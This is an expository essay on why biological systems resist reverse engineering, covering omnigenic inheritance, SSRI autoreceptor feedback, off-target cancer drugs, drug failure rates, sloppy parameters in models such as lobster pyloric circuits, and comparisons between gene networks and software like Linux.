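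In the omnigenic model, a small number of core genes affect the trait directly. The rest, the peripheral genes, affect it by changing the activity of core genes, often through several intermediate steps. In its simplest form, the effect of peripheral gene *j* on the trait is

bⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ,

where wⱼₖ is how much gene *j* changes the activity of core gene *k*, and cₖ is how much that activity changes the trait. Each bⱼ may be tiny, but there are many of them. If 20 core genes each accounted for 0.5 per cent of the inherited variation and 9,000 peripheral genes for 0.01 per cent each (invented numbers), the core genes would explain 10 per cent of it and the peripheral genes 90 per cent.

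If the same network serves many traits, pleiotropy will be widespread. A second trait has its own core genes, but a peripheral gene that slightly changes the activity of everything around it will probably affect those core genes too. An association study could then correctly identify thousands of genes and still reveal little about how a disease works.

How widely the effects of a change spread depends on how many of the w's are close to zero. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) argues that gene networks are modular enough to confine most effects to particular pathways, instead of letting every gene affect every trait. This is Simon's near-decomposability applied to genes. The boundary between core and periphery is also uncertain. *DNA-damage-associated protein co-expression network in cardiomyocytes informs on tolerance to genetic variation* (2025)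 suggests that genes probably lie on a graded scale between the two, in which case the number of core genes depends on where a researcher sets the cutoff.

The paper on type 1 diabetes calls the model a well-supported explanation of why association studies keep finding thousands of weak effects. But the model was built to explain that pattern, and a disease with no distinct core could produce the same pattern. Experiments that disturb genes directly are a better test. The 2026 review of network topology cites one in which core genes responded to disturbances in a coordinated way and often interacted with one another. However, *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) notes that after researchers match a variant to a gene, they often cannot tell how the gene affects the trait. Most of the evidence supports many weak influences, but it is much less clear that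 they act through a small core of genes.

### Serotonin and the drug that first works backwards

Indirect influence can also reverse the effect of a drug over time. Many antidepressants are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, or SSRIs, which block the transporter that clears serotonin away. Most of the serotonin in the forebrain comes from neurons whose cell bodies lie in the raphe nuclei, a group of clusters in the brainstem. One would expect blocking the transporter simply to increase serotonin signalling, but these neurons also monitor their own output:

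1. The drug blocks the transporter, and serotonin builds up around the cell bodies as well as in the forebrain.
2. It binds there to autoreceptors, which are receptors on a neuron for the chemical that the neuron itself releases. The ones involved here are called 5-HT1A receptors.
3. The autoreceptors make the neurons fire less often, so they release less serotonin.
4. Over weeks of treatment the autoreceptors seem to become less sensitive, and firing recovers.

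*Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors Potentiate the Rapid Antidepressant-Like Effects* found that three days of the SSRI citalopram reduced the average activity of serotonin neurons in rats by 70 per cent. The autoreceptors still work fully after so short a treatment. In *Chronic antidepressant potentiates spontaneous activity of dorsal raphe serotonergic neurons*, mice received citalopram for 28 days, and their serotonin neurons, recorded outside the body, fired significantly faster than those from untreated mice.

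A minimal model shows how one drug can do both. Let F be the firing rate, S the serotonin level, k the rate of clearance and g the strength of the feedback. If S = F/k and F = 1 − gS, then

F = k/(k + g) and S = 1/(k + g).

The numbers below are arbitrary, with a drug that halves clearance and feedback that later falls to a quarter of its strength.

| | Clearance k | Feedback g | Firing F | Serotonin S |
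|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the drug** | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **First days** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **After weeks** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Firing first falls by a third and later rises to a third above its original rate, although the drug's action on the transporter never changes. Firing ends above its original rate only if the feedback has weakened by a larger factor than clearance has. A researcher who measured firing only in the first days would get the direction of the later effect wrong.

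Good evidence supports the first half of this account. *In vivo electrophysiological recordings of the effects of antidepressant drugs* reviews experiments in which drugs that block 5-HT1A receptors counteracted the early fall in firing. The second half is less settled. SSRIs take about three weeks to relieve depression, and *Transcriptional dysregulation of 5-HT1A autoreceptors in mental illness* describes the common proposal that patients improve only once the autoreceptors have lost sensitivity. But *Monitoring serotonin signaling on a subsecond time scale* notes that some studies of long treatment found more sensitive autoreceptors, and that studies also disagree on whether serotonin levels stay raised. In the mouse experiment, the treated neurons still fired faster when the researchers blocked autoinhibition and incoming signals, so something in the neurons themselves had changed too.

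Another route besides the autoreceptor is a loop that runs from the raphe through the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and back. *Computational studies of the role of serotonin in the basal ganglia* simulated this loop. Halving the removal of serotonin in the striatum would have doubled its level there if nothing else had changed, but in the simulation raphe firing fell by 44 per cent and the level rose by only about 12 per cent, from 0.846 to 0.944 nanomolar.

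The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has compared this sort of regulation to people who reach Gmail by typing "Google" into Bing and then "Gmail" into Google. The comparison conveys how indirect the control is, but it makes the detour seem pointless. Engineers routinely use feedback that reduces output when the level gets too high, as in a thermostat. An engineer repairing a heating system knows the thermostat is there, but pharmacologists had to discover the autoreceptors and are still working out what else adjusts during treatment.

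### Cancer drugs without their targets

Developers of targeted cancer drugs look for a protein that tumour cells need and then for a chemical that blocks it. MELK, which is unusually abundant in many tumours, seemed to be one such protein. More than a dozen publications had reported that cancer cells stopped multiplying when researchers reduced or blocked it, and a drug against it, OTS167, was in clinical trials. Jason Sheltzer's laboratory chose MELK as a positive control, a gene whose removal the researchers were certain would harm the cells. Sheltzer told Wang in *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer* that the cells seemed unaffected, and that the researchers long thought they were doing the experiment wrong.

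In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) used CRISPR to cut the *MELK* gene at seven places. Melanoma cells with the damaged gene doubled in 16.8 hours on average, compared with 16.9 hours for controls. The cells might have adapted while the researchers were growing them, so the team also mixed edited and unedited cells and followed them from the start. In 13 cancer cell lines, the share of cells with a disrupted *MELK* gene never fell by more than a factor of 2.5, while the share with disruptions in genes known to be essential fell by up to a hundredfold. OTS167 was just as potent in cells with the damaged *MELK* gene. In one breast cancer line, it halved growth at an average of 11 nanomolar in those cells and 10 nanomolar in controls.

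The same laboratory then tested ten drugs and six more supposed targets. *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2019) reports that the cells multiplied without the proteins the drugs were supposed to block, and that every drug killed cells that lacked its target as effectively as cells that had it.

Backup could explain why the cells survived without the proteins, a possibility Ann Lin raised in MDedge's *Many experimental drugs veer off course when targeting cancer*, but it cannot explain why the drugs still worked. A drug cannot kill a cell by blocking a protein the cell lacks, so at least in these cells the drugs must have acted on something else. The tests covered only multiplication in a dish, and some of the proteins may help a tumour in other ways, such as by giving it a blood supply. A drug that blocks 95 per cent of a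 protein's activity may also affect a cell differently from a deletion that removes all of it.

The earlier error came partly from RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity by destroying its RNA but can also destroy the RNA of other genes. The drugs had unintended targets too. The two methods seemed to confirm each other, but both were probably harming the cells by other routes. These mistakes are related to pleiotropy but distinct from it, because the drug has several effects and the gene may not. In practice they are easy to confuse, since in both cases someone changes what looks like one thing and several things respond.

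Finding a drug's real target can show that the drug is still worth pursuing. Lin and colleagues discovered that one of the ten, OTS964, blocks CDK11, a protein that many cancer cells do need. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* (2026) therefore tested OTS964 on a kidney cancer and found that it slowed the cancer cells' growth and prolonged the survival of animals with transplanted tumours.

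A drug can also help patients even if the accepted explanation of how it works is wrong. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, says in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that many psychiatric drugs and perhaps some cancer drugs are "magic shotguns", which work by hitting several targets at once. The accepted explanation of how lithium works has changed during his career, but the drug has continued to work. A wrong explanation does make it harder to choose the right patients, however. According to the 2019 study, trials that select patients by a biological marker succeed about twice as often as trials that do not.

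### How often drugs fail, and why

Most drugs that reach human trials never reach the market. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023 as 47 per cent in Phase I, 28 per cent in Phase II and 55 per cent in Phase III, followed by 92 per cent at the regulator. Multiplied together, these give

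0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067,

or about one drug in fifteen. The rate differs about fourfold between fields, from 19.1 per cent for blood diseases to 4.5 per cent for respiratory ones, with cancer at 4.7 per cent, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the white paper behind those figures. More recently, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found industry-wide success rates unchanged from the year before.

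Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected the reasons that studies reported for drug failures between 1963 and 2016. On average, 77 per cent were biological, meaning that the drug did not work well enough, was unsafe, or reached the wrong concentration in the body. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it. A critic objected that a biological reason for stopping a trial is not necessarily a biological cause. Filipova, Fox and colleagues accept in their reply, *Six decades of evidence* (2026), that the figure covers reported reasons, not ultimate causes. They also cite an analysis of late-stage failures that attributed 57 per cent to lack of efficacy, 17 per cent to safety and 22 per cent to commercial decisions.

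Pleiotropy most readily explains the safety failures, since a protein that drives a disease may do necessary work elsewhere in the body. But some safety failures occur because drugs act on unintended proteins. Pleiotropy can also contribute to poor efficacy, if side effects keep doctors from giving a high enough dose. However, a drug may also fail to work because its target never mattered in the disease, another protein compensated, the animals used in testing differed from people, or the trial enrolled the wrong patients. The reported categories do not distinguish between these causes.

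Changes over time are more informative, because success rates have changed while human biology has stayed the same. Norstella puts Phase I success at over 75 per cent in 2006–08 and below 40 per cent in the latest three-year period. It attributes the decline partly to companies taking on less familiar diseases, stopping weak drugs earlier and abandoning drugs that competitors have overtaken. Trial design may also matter. In *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* (2025), trials with 50 or more centres had about a tenth of the odds of failing, though they may also have had richer sponsors. AstraZeneca's success rate rose from 4 to 19 per cent after the company changed how it chose targets, patients and doses, among other things. Because it made these changes together, their separate effects can't be measured, but the rise supports Grove's complaint about how drug companies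 work.

Roland reports that, among small and emerging companies, drug programmes using AI had a Phase I success rate of 75 per cent, well above that of comparable programmes without it. In Phase II, the success rates were about the same. The group using AI is small. Most of its programmes used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. A better molecule may well be safer, but it will still fail in Phase II if blocking the target does not help the patient.

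## Many mechanisms for one behaviour: the limits of inference from data

Underdetermination, in which several explanations fit the same data, can lead drug developers to the wrong target. Because of it, even investigators who know every part of a system and how the parts connect may be unable to work out how strongly each part acts, or which of several possible mechanisms the system uses.

### A product and its factors

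Suppose that a system multiplies its input x by two unknown numbers:

y = a·b·x.

Suppose a system's output y is its input x multiplied by two unknown constants, a and b. If y is always six times x, then a·b = 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 60 and 0.1. A million more measurements of x and y would fix the product more precisely but would not determine a or b individually.

In a cell, x might be the number of copies of a gene, b the number of RNA molecules per copy, and a the number of protein molecules per RNA. A biologist who counts only proteins can't distinguish a cell with 20 RNAs per gene copy and 30 proteins per RNA from one with 2 RNAs per gene copy and 300 proteins per RNA. Knockouts don't help, since setting either a or b to zero stops the output, but counting the RNAs would distinguish the two cells.

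Rate constants, the numbers that set the speeds of chemical reactions, can trade off in the same way. Suppose that a receptor binds a signalling molecule at rate k₁ and releases it at rate k₂. Once binding and release balance, the share of occupied receptors at concentration x is

x / (x + k₂/k₁),

so the data fix only the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 1 and 10 give the same share as rates of 100 and 1,000. The faster pair reaches the balance a hundred times sooner, so a biologist with a quick enough instrument could still tell them apart. Models of cell signalling often contain dozens of rate constants, and small changes in many of them can cancel out in ways that nobody would notice from reading the equations.

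### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how many versions of one circuit would produce the same behaviour, the pyloric rhythm that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. A small group of neurons produces this rhythm by firing in bursts in a fixed order: a pacemaker, then a neuron called LP, then several called PY. The pacemaker inhibits the others, which fire as they recover. Biologists had already worked out the wiring, so the unknowns were the strengths of the connections and the properties of the neurons.

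The simulation had one model cell for each of the three groups. Prinz and colleagues used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how many ion channels of each kind they had (channels let electric charge through a cell's membrane). That gave 150 combinations of cells. Seven synapses, or connections, linked the cells. Four had five possible strengths and three had six, which gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. The total was

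150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits,

and simulating them all took several months.

About 20 per cent of the circuits produced the bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the cycle's length and the gaps between bursts, each lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) passed.

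All 150 combinations of cells appeared among these circuits. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from absent to strong enough to almost completely control the receiving cell. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 per cent of the maximum strength in only one in a thousand of the circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. Prinz and colleagues showed two circuits with nearly identical rhythms that differed at least threefold in every property they plotted.

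Measuring the rhythm more precisely would have done little to narrow down the circuits that could produce it. Keeping only those within 10 per cent of one medium-speed circuit on all 15 features left 633 circuits, and most synapses still varied over the whole range.

Still, nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test, so the values can't be arbitrary. They have to balance one another, which makes averages misleading. Suppose one animal has a = 1 and b = 6, and another has a = 6 and b = 1, so that both have a product of 6. Averaging the two animals gives 3.5 for each number and a product of 12.25, which describes neither animal. Neuroscientists commonly average their data, and Prinz and colleagues point out that this treats the differences between animals as noise. Lazebnik's imaginary biologists could safely combine measurements from many radios, because a manufacturer had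 made them alike.

### Real animals, and circuits under stress

A simulation can show that many circuits would work, but not that lobsters use them. Prinz and colleagues called their circuits "semi-realistic" because they had left out two types of neuron and simplified the shapes of the rest. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. The database would look the same even if every lobster produced much the same rhythm by tightly controlling the same properties.

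Measurements on animals mostly support Prinz and colleagues. Goaillard et al. (2009) cite experiments in which the currents and synaptic strengths of neurons of the same type varied several-fold between individuals. Some of these properties also varied together, as they would if a change in one had to balance a change in another. Independent measurement errors would not produce such correlations, though a shared error might.

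Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can behave differently under stress. In later simulations, researchers added dopamine, or a drug that blocks certain potassium channels, and kept only the circuits that still responded correctly. These circuits still differed widely in some of their properties. Crabs have a similar circuit, and when researchers warm it, the rhythm speeds up but keeps its order over a wide range of temperatures. At extreme temperatures the rhythm breaks down, and it does so differently in different animals. Observing the animals only at comfortable temperatures would not have revealed these differences.

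### Sloppy models

Trying every combination is practical only for a small circuit. With 48 rate constants and five values for each, there would be about 3.6 × 10³³ combinations. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, instead calculated how much a model's behaviour changes when its parameters (the adjustable numbers in it) move slightly away from their published values. They measured the change with a cost function:

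C(θ) = ½ × the average of [(y(θ, t) − y(θ*, t)) / σ]².

θ stands for all the parameters together, θ* for their published values, y for the amount of a molecule at time t, and σ for the largest amount that molecule reaches. The average runs over all the molecules, times and experimental conditions. C is zero at the published values and grows as the behaviour departs from the original.

The Hessian is the table of the cost function's second derivatives,

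Hⱼₖ = ∂²C / ∂(log θⱼ) ∂(log θₖ),

which describes how steeply the cost curves upward when parameters *j* and *k* change. The logarithms make a doubling count equally whether a parameter is large or small. The product a·b·x shows what the table reveals. If a rises by a small proportion p and b by a small proportion q, the output rises by about p + q. Measured relative to the original output, the cost is ½(p + q)², and the Hessian is

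| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

Its eigenvectors are the independent directions in which the parameters can change, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The direction that raises a and b by equal proportions has an eigenvalue of 2, while the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same proportion has an eigenvalue of 0, because the output stays the same. Gutenkunst and colleagues call directions with large eigenvalues stiff and directions with small ones sloppy. The uncertainty that data leave along a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ, so an eigenvalue a million times smaller means an uncertainty a thousand times larger.

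Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was over a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no natural cutoff separated the important directions from the unimportant ones. A modeller could not just delete the sloppy parameters, because each direction mixed many parameters.

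More data of the same kind would help little. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how uncertain the parameters of each model would be if the model were exactly right and there were a hundred times as many measurements as parameters, with each measurement accurate to 10 per cent. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

A model can still predict well when its parameters are poorly known. Kevin Brown and colleagues had earlier fitted a model of how cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters, to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 40. Yet all the parameter sets that fitted the data gave nearly the same prediction for the activity of the protein ERK with a neighbouring pathway blocked. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions. The data had fixed the stiff combinations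 of parameters, and the predictions depended on little else, just as knowing that a·b = 6 is enough to predict the output for a new x.

The same example shows where such predictions fail. Suppose an intervention adds one RNA per gene copy, which raises b by 1. If a is 2, the output rises from 6x to 8x, but if a is 60, it rises from 6x to 66x. Both values of a fit the old data perfectly. A model can predict some interventions well and others badly, so a modeller has to check each prediction across the whole range of parameters that fit. Even this check is reliable only if the model has the right parts. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that one pathway in a model, suitably adjusted, may stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell. A biologist who relied on that model and blocked one pathway to shut down the process might see no effect, as with backup genes.

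Researchers have also found sloppiness in models of the forces between atoms and in fits of sums of exponential curves, so it is not a product of evolution. It seems to arise whenever many parameters affect an output in overlapping ways, but Gutenkunst and colleagues could not fully explain why it was so strong in their biological examples.

### Can better experiments fix the parameters?

Critics argue that sloppiness comes from the choice of experiments and that better ones could determine the parameters. Counting RNAs does this for a·b·x. Gutenkunst and colleagues agree in principle that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments that separate the parts and measure each parameter on its own would not produce it.

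They object to the effort that direct measurement would take. The ERK prediction involves 24 of the model's 48 parameters. To predict it as well from direct measurements, biologists would have to measure all 24 to within 25 per cent, and even one such measurement inside a living cell would be difficult. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25 per cent. Fitting the whole model to 14 ordinary experiments had worked better.

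The critics are right that the parameters can be known, and Gutenkunst and colleagues make a good case that measuring them all is often a waste of effort. How many are worth measuring depends on the kind of understanding a biologist wants. Repairing a fault requires only the parameters that the fault or the repair depends on, while explaining how the cell works may require measuring quantities that no current prediction needs.

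### A robot and the wrong code

So far the wiring was known or assumed and only the numerical values were in doubt, but data can also fail to distinguish between different mechanisms. Marom, Meir and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (2009) with a Lego robot that steered using a network of living brain cells in a dish. The robot had two ultrasonic sensors, each of which triggered electrical stimulation at a different place in the network. A computer used the order in which eight of the neurons first fired to work out which side the nearest obstacle was on, and drove the wheels accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles throughout a 1,500-second run.

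Marom and colleagues then imagined a neurophysiologist who did not know this rule and suspected that the network signalled the obstacle's side by its total firing rate, meaning the number of spikes from moment to moment, regardless of which neuron fires. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time. Most neurophysiologists would count this as good support for the theory, but the robot did not use the total firing rate.

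The classifier correctly found that the firing rate contained information about the obstacle, but it could not show whether the robot used that information (a distinction that also matters when researchers interpret trained neural networks). An experimenter could test this by changing the total firing while preserving the order of first spikes, then checking whether the robot still steered correctly. But the experimenter would first have to consider that the robot might use the order instead, and Marom and colleagues doubt that many physiologists look for an alternative when their theory already predicts 80 or 90 per cent of the results.

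One of the paper's reviewers, Ehud Ahissar, suggested testing the competing theories under more and more extreme conditions until one of them failed. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which they had given a single rule. But they thought an evolved system might have no single design principle, so different models could do best under different extreme conditions.

### Is reverse engineering hopeless?

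In *Can biological complexity be reverse engineered?*, the philosopher Sara Green (2015) separates two problems that these examples combine. She calls one of them "synchronic underdetermination". It arises when low-level processes and the abilities of the whole system have many-to-many relations at one time. In lobster circuits, many combinations of synapses and neurons can produce the same rhythm, and a single circuit can produce many rhythms because signalling chemicals change how its neurons behave.

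In diachronic underdetermination, the relations themselves change over time, so a correct account of a mechanism may become wrong while the behaviour it explains stays the same. The lobster's circuit is again an example. In a talk published by the National Academies, a speaker from Eve Marder's laboratory described how such networks keep functioning while the animal grows. Measuring every synapse on one day would solve the synchronic problem for that animal on that day, but not the diachronic one.

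The biophysicists Erez Braun and Shimon Marom drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from yeast and from networks of cultured neurons. According to Green, they considered reverse engineering hopeless, in principle as well as in practice. *Universality, complexity and the praxis of biology* (2015) describes yeast populations that adapted to unforeseen challenges within a few generations and passed the new state on to their descendants. Braun and Marom also found that fluctuations in a protein's level did not reflect any specific molecular mechanism, apparently because some buffering process hid the details. Biologists therefore seemed able to infer little about one level of organisation from observations at another. Braun and Marom blamed this partly on experimenters' habit of isolating parts from their surroundings. They wanted biologists to begin by finding out which variables matter, because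 otherwise, they wrote, experimental biology becomes "a fishing expedition".

The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner had been equally blunt about systems biology, which tries to model many interacting parts of a cell together. His *Sequences and consequences* (2010) called deducing a system's function from its behaviour an inverse problem "that is impossible to solve". An inverse problem requires working backward from effects to causes, and a·b·x is a very small example. It can't be solved from the output alone, but it becomes easy when someone measures an intermediate step. Brenner's claim is therefore reasonable when biologists have only behaviour to work from, but too strong for biology as a whole, since they can often look inside the system. Braun and Marom's argument about change is harder to answer, because what biologists see inside one culture may not hold for another culture or for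 the same one later.

Being unable to infer a cause from data does not show that the cause is missing. In the example, a and b have definite values whether or not anybody can discover them. The philosopher Amihud Gilead (2015) therefore takes the argument too far in *The Twilight of Determinism*, where he treats Braun and Marom's findings as evidence that living systems are not fully determined by causes.

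Green agrees with Braun and Marom that biologists should study whole, changing systems, but thinks the two have confused reverse engineering with naive reductionism. In *The Sum of the Parts*, Gross and Green (2017) distinguish two easily confused kinds of reductionism. Modular reductionism assumes that a system's behaviour comes from the separate activities of distinct parts, while bottom-up reductionism assumes that small-scale causes explain everything at larger scales. Reverse engineering requires neither assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, engineers often examine a machine to find a design principle, a general relation between structure and function that they can reuse elsewhere. They can find such a principle without identifying the single correct list of parts and values.

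In the lobster simulations, the pacemaker inhibits LP and PY through both fast and slow synapses. In the circuits that passed the stricter test, the fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. LP therefore recovered sooner and fired first. Experiments on the animals had found the same pattern. Some circuits with the opposite arrangement produced the bursts in the wrong order. The principle that the cell released sooner from inhibition fires first holds across very different circuits and explains some of the failures. However, part of the order was built in, because Prinz and colleagues had chosen LP cells that recovered faster than the PY cells.

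Kaneko (2026), in *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling*, similarly recommends simple models that represent a whole class of systems over detailed models with many parameters. These simple models are more useful for explaining how a kind of system can work than for repairing a particular one. A biologist who knew why LP fires before PY would still not know which synapse to strengthen in a lobster whose rhythm had failed. Philosophers and biologists also disagree about how far a principle found in one system will hold in another, where the surrounding network may change what the same arrangement does.

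Green's reply also offers a way to study systems that change, because a principle can describe how they change. Prinz and colleagues suggested that each animal's circuit has a target level of activity and adjusts its channels and synapses to stay near it. If so, the channel and synapse values could drift for years while the adjustment rule stayed the same, and researchers would look for the rule. Prinz and colleagues did not know how a circuit could detect that its rhythm was wrong. Each neuron might follow a local rule about its own activity, or the circuit might rely on sensory signals from the stomach muscles it drives.

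## How different software really is

Lobster circuits, backup genes in yeast and proteins with several jobs all support the claim that cells are hard to debug. But researchers have compared large programs with cells and found that the programs are more tangled by some measures. This counts against the argument's other assumption, that people design programs with separate parts, each with a clear job.

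### Linux and E. coli

*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan et al., 2010) compares gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* with Linux, an operating system (the program that runs a computer's hardware and starts its other programs). Linux consists of functions, pieces of code that each do one task and can call other functions to do part of it. The call graph is the network formed by drawing an arrow from each function to every function it calls. In the bacterium's network, arrows run from genes whose proteins control other genes to the genes they control.

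The researchers sorted the parts of both networks into three levels. Master regulators control other parts, and no part controls them. Middle managers control some parts and are controlled by others. Workhorses control nothing. The table gives the results as Zimmer (2010) reported them in *Linux Versus E. coli*.

| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the network** | 1,378 interactions | 12,391 functions |
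| **Master regulators and middle managers** | under 5% of parts | over 80% of parts |
| **Modules that overlap** | 5% | about 80% |
| **Oldest parts** | workhorses | many are masters or middle managers |

(Zimmer describes the 1,378 as interactions, though the number may refer to genes.)

The bacterium's network is a pyramid, with a few regulators at the top and a broad base of workhorses, each controlled by one gene or a handful. Linux is closer to an upside-down pyramid, in which thousands of functions call a small set of generic ones. A module here is everything that one master regulator controls, directly or through others. Two Linux modules overlap if, for example, both end up calling the function that copies a block of memory. The evolved network's modules share fewer parts and are more independent than the designed network's, which is the opposite of what the usual argument implies.

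Mark Gerstein, the senior researcher on the study, gave a reason in Yale's press release, *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010). Programmers save time and money by reusing existing routines. But even a simple update to a generic routine can disrupt much of the system, so programmers have to keep adjusting such routines. Nobody makes these adjustments in a bacterium, so if half its processes relied on one generic part, a random mutation in that part could kill it. Selection therefore favours specialised parts.

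The rates of change fit this explanation. In Linux, the highly connected generic functions changed quickly, whereas in *E. coli*, selection tightly constrained the most connected parts of the network, and the old workhorse genes had changed little. But programmers do not always rewrite shared code. *Does evolution conserve software code in a similar way to genes?*, a blog post on four large Python libraries, describes a function that programmers changed only once, although they added or modified its callers 527 times. A shared part that works and has a stable interface may need no tuning.

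Overlap between modules also matters less in a program than in a cell. When two parts of Linux call the same copying function, each call normally has its own working memory and returns its result to the caller. A programmer who pauses the program inside that function can see the chain of calls that led there. In a cell, two processes that use the same protein draw on one pool of molecules, so heavy use by one can leave less for the other. The protein also doesn't show which signal caused the cell to make it. If four in five modules overlapped in a cell, as they do in Linux, they would probably be much harder to untangle.

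Both maps also leave things out. The bacterial one covers the control of genes but not the chemical reactions and contacts between proteins through which modules also affect one another. A call graph taken from source code can miss calls made through function pointers, which let a running program choose which function to call. Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) notes that such calls are uncommon in source code but can be very common when a program runs. According to the same post, the Linux kernel, the core of the system, had 259,939 functions in January 2026, about 21 times the earlier figure, although the two counts may follow different rules. *E. coli* may also be an unusually tidy organism. Zimmer suggested that the human network could look more like Linux once it is mapped.

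A different definition of a module removes most of the contrast. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020), in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, studied Debian, a collection of Linux software whose packages depend on one another. They used a standard index,

Q = (share of links that fall inside groups) − (share expected by chance).

If ten groups had equal shares of the links, a tenth of the links would fall inside groups by chance. If 80 per cent actually did, Q would be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Debian's recent releases score about 0.7, and the gene networks of five microbes, including *E. coli*, score between 0.55 and 0.8. Packages can therefore share a lot and still form distinct groups, if they share mostly within their own group. Yan and colleagues counted any common part as overlap, while Q is based on how many links fall inside groups compared with chance. Neither result supports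 the idea that software is neat and cells are tangled.

### Components that everything else needs

Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, compared how often components occur in the genomes of about 500 bacterial species and in the software on more than 2 million Linux computers. They examined genes involved in metabolism and 200,000 software packages, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes*. In both systems, the components that many others depend on were also the most widespread. The number of components that all the others needed was roughly the square root of the number of interdependent components, so a system of 10,000 such components would have a core of about 100.

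Maslov expected the rule to apply only where components come from a common pool and each system adds or drops them independently. Linux users install packages this way, and bacteria pass genes to one another. Maslov thought Windows, which comes from a single company, would not follow the rule. Animals also exchange genes far less freely than bacteria do.

Evolution and programming can produce similar statistics without building systems in the same way. Haegeman and Weitz (2012), in *A neutral theory of genome evolution and the frequency distribution of genes*, modelled bacteria that reproduce, die, and gain and lose genes, with no gene more useful than another. The model still produced many rare genes, many common ones and few in between, much as real genomes do. *The Origin of Shared Emergent Properties in Discrete Systems* derives a similar pattern from general statistical principles, and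 finds it both in how many species share a protein and in how often each symbol occurs in a large software package. A component's frequency alone is therefore weak evidence of whether it matters, and weaker evidence of how it works. The dependencies that Pang and Maslov add are more informative, but knowing that everything needs a component still reveals little about what it does.

### Changing programs at random

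Deleting a yeast gene often has no visible effect, while programs have a reputation for failing over a single wrong character. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested that reputation on 22 programs, from sorting routines of about 35 lines to an audio encoder of 59,000. They made one random change to each version of a program, by copying, deleting or swapping statements, and then ran the program's tests. They did the same with the lower-level instructions that the processor executes. They changed only code that the tests ran, because a change anywhere else would have passed automatically.

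On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2 per cent. Weak tests might explain some of this, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs with very different tests.

| Programs | Share of statements that the tests run | Altered versions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Four sorting routines** | 100% | 26.7% |
| **Four programs from a research collection** | 82–96% | 29.8% |
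| **Fourteen programs in practical use** | 38% on average | 43.7% |

The programs in practical use have the least thorough tests and the highest pass rate, so some of their altered versions probably contain faults that the tests missed. The 27 to 30 per cent from the well-tested programs is a safer estimate. Schulte and colleagues also read 35 altered versions of one sorting routine, all of which had passed the tests, and found that all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that had no effect on the result, and six did unnecessary work. The rest had changes such as a redundant check or a lost shortcut.

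Schulte and colleagues suspected that decades of editing and commercial competition had made software robust, much as selection makes organisms robust. The sorting routines make this doubtful, since they are short textbook procedures and more than a quarter of the changes to them did no harm. The researchers also give a simpler explanation, which is that any procedure can take many equivalent forms and a random change sometimes turns one into another. If so, finding that a part can be removed with no visible effect is weak evidence that evolution built the system.

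The paper also cites an estimate that about 16 per cent of mutations in fruit flies, and 30 per cent in the group that includes humans, are effectively neutral. The estimate excludes mutations that make no difference at all. These figures are close to those for software, but that may be a coincidence, because a mutation in an animal counts as neutral when its effect is too small for selection to act on, while a change to a program counts as neutral when the program still passes its tests.

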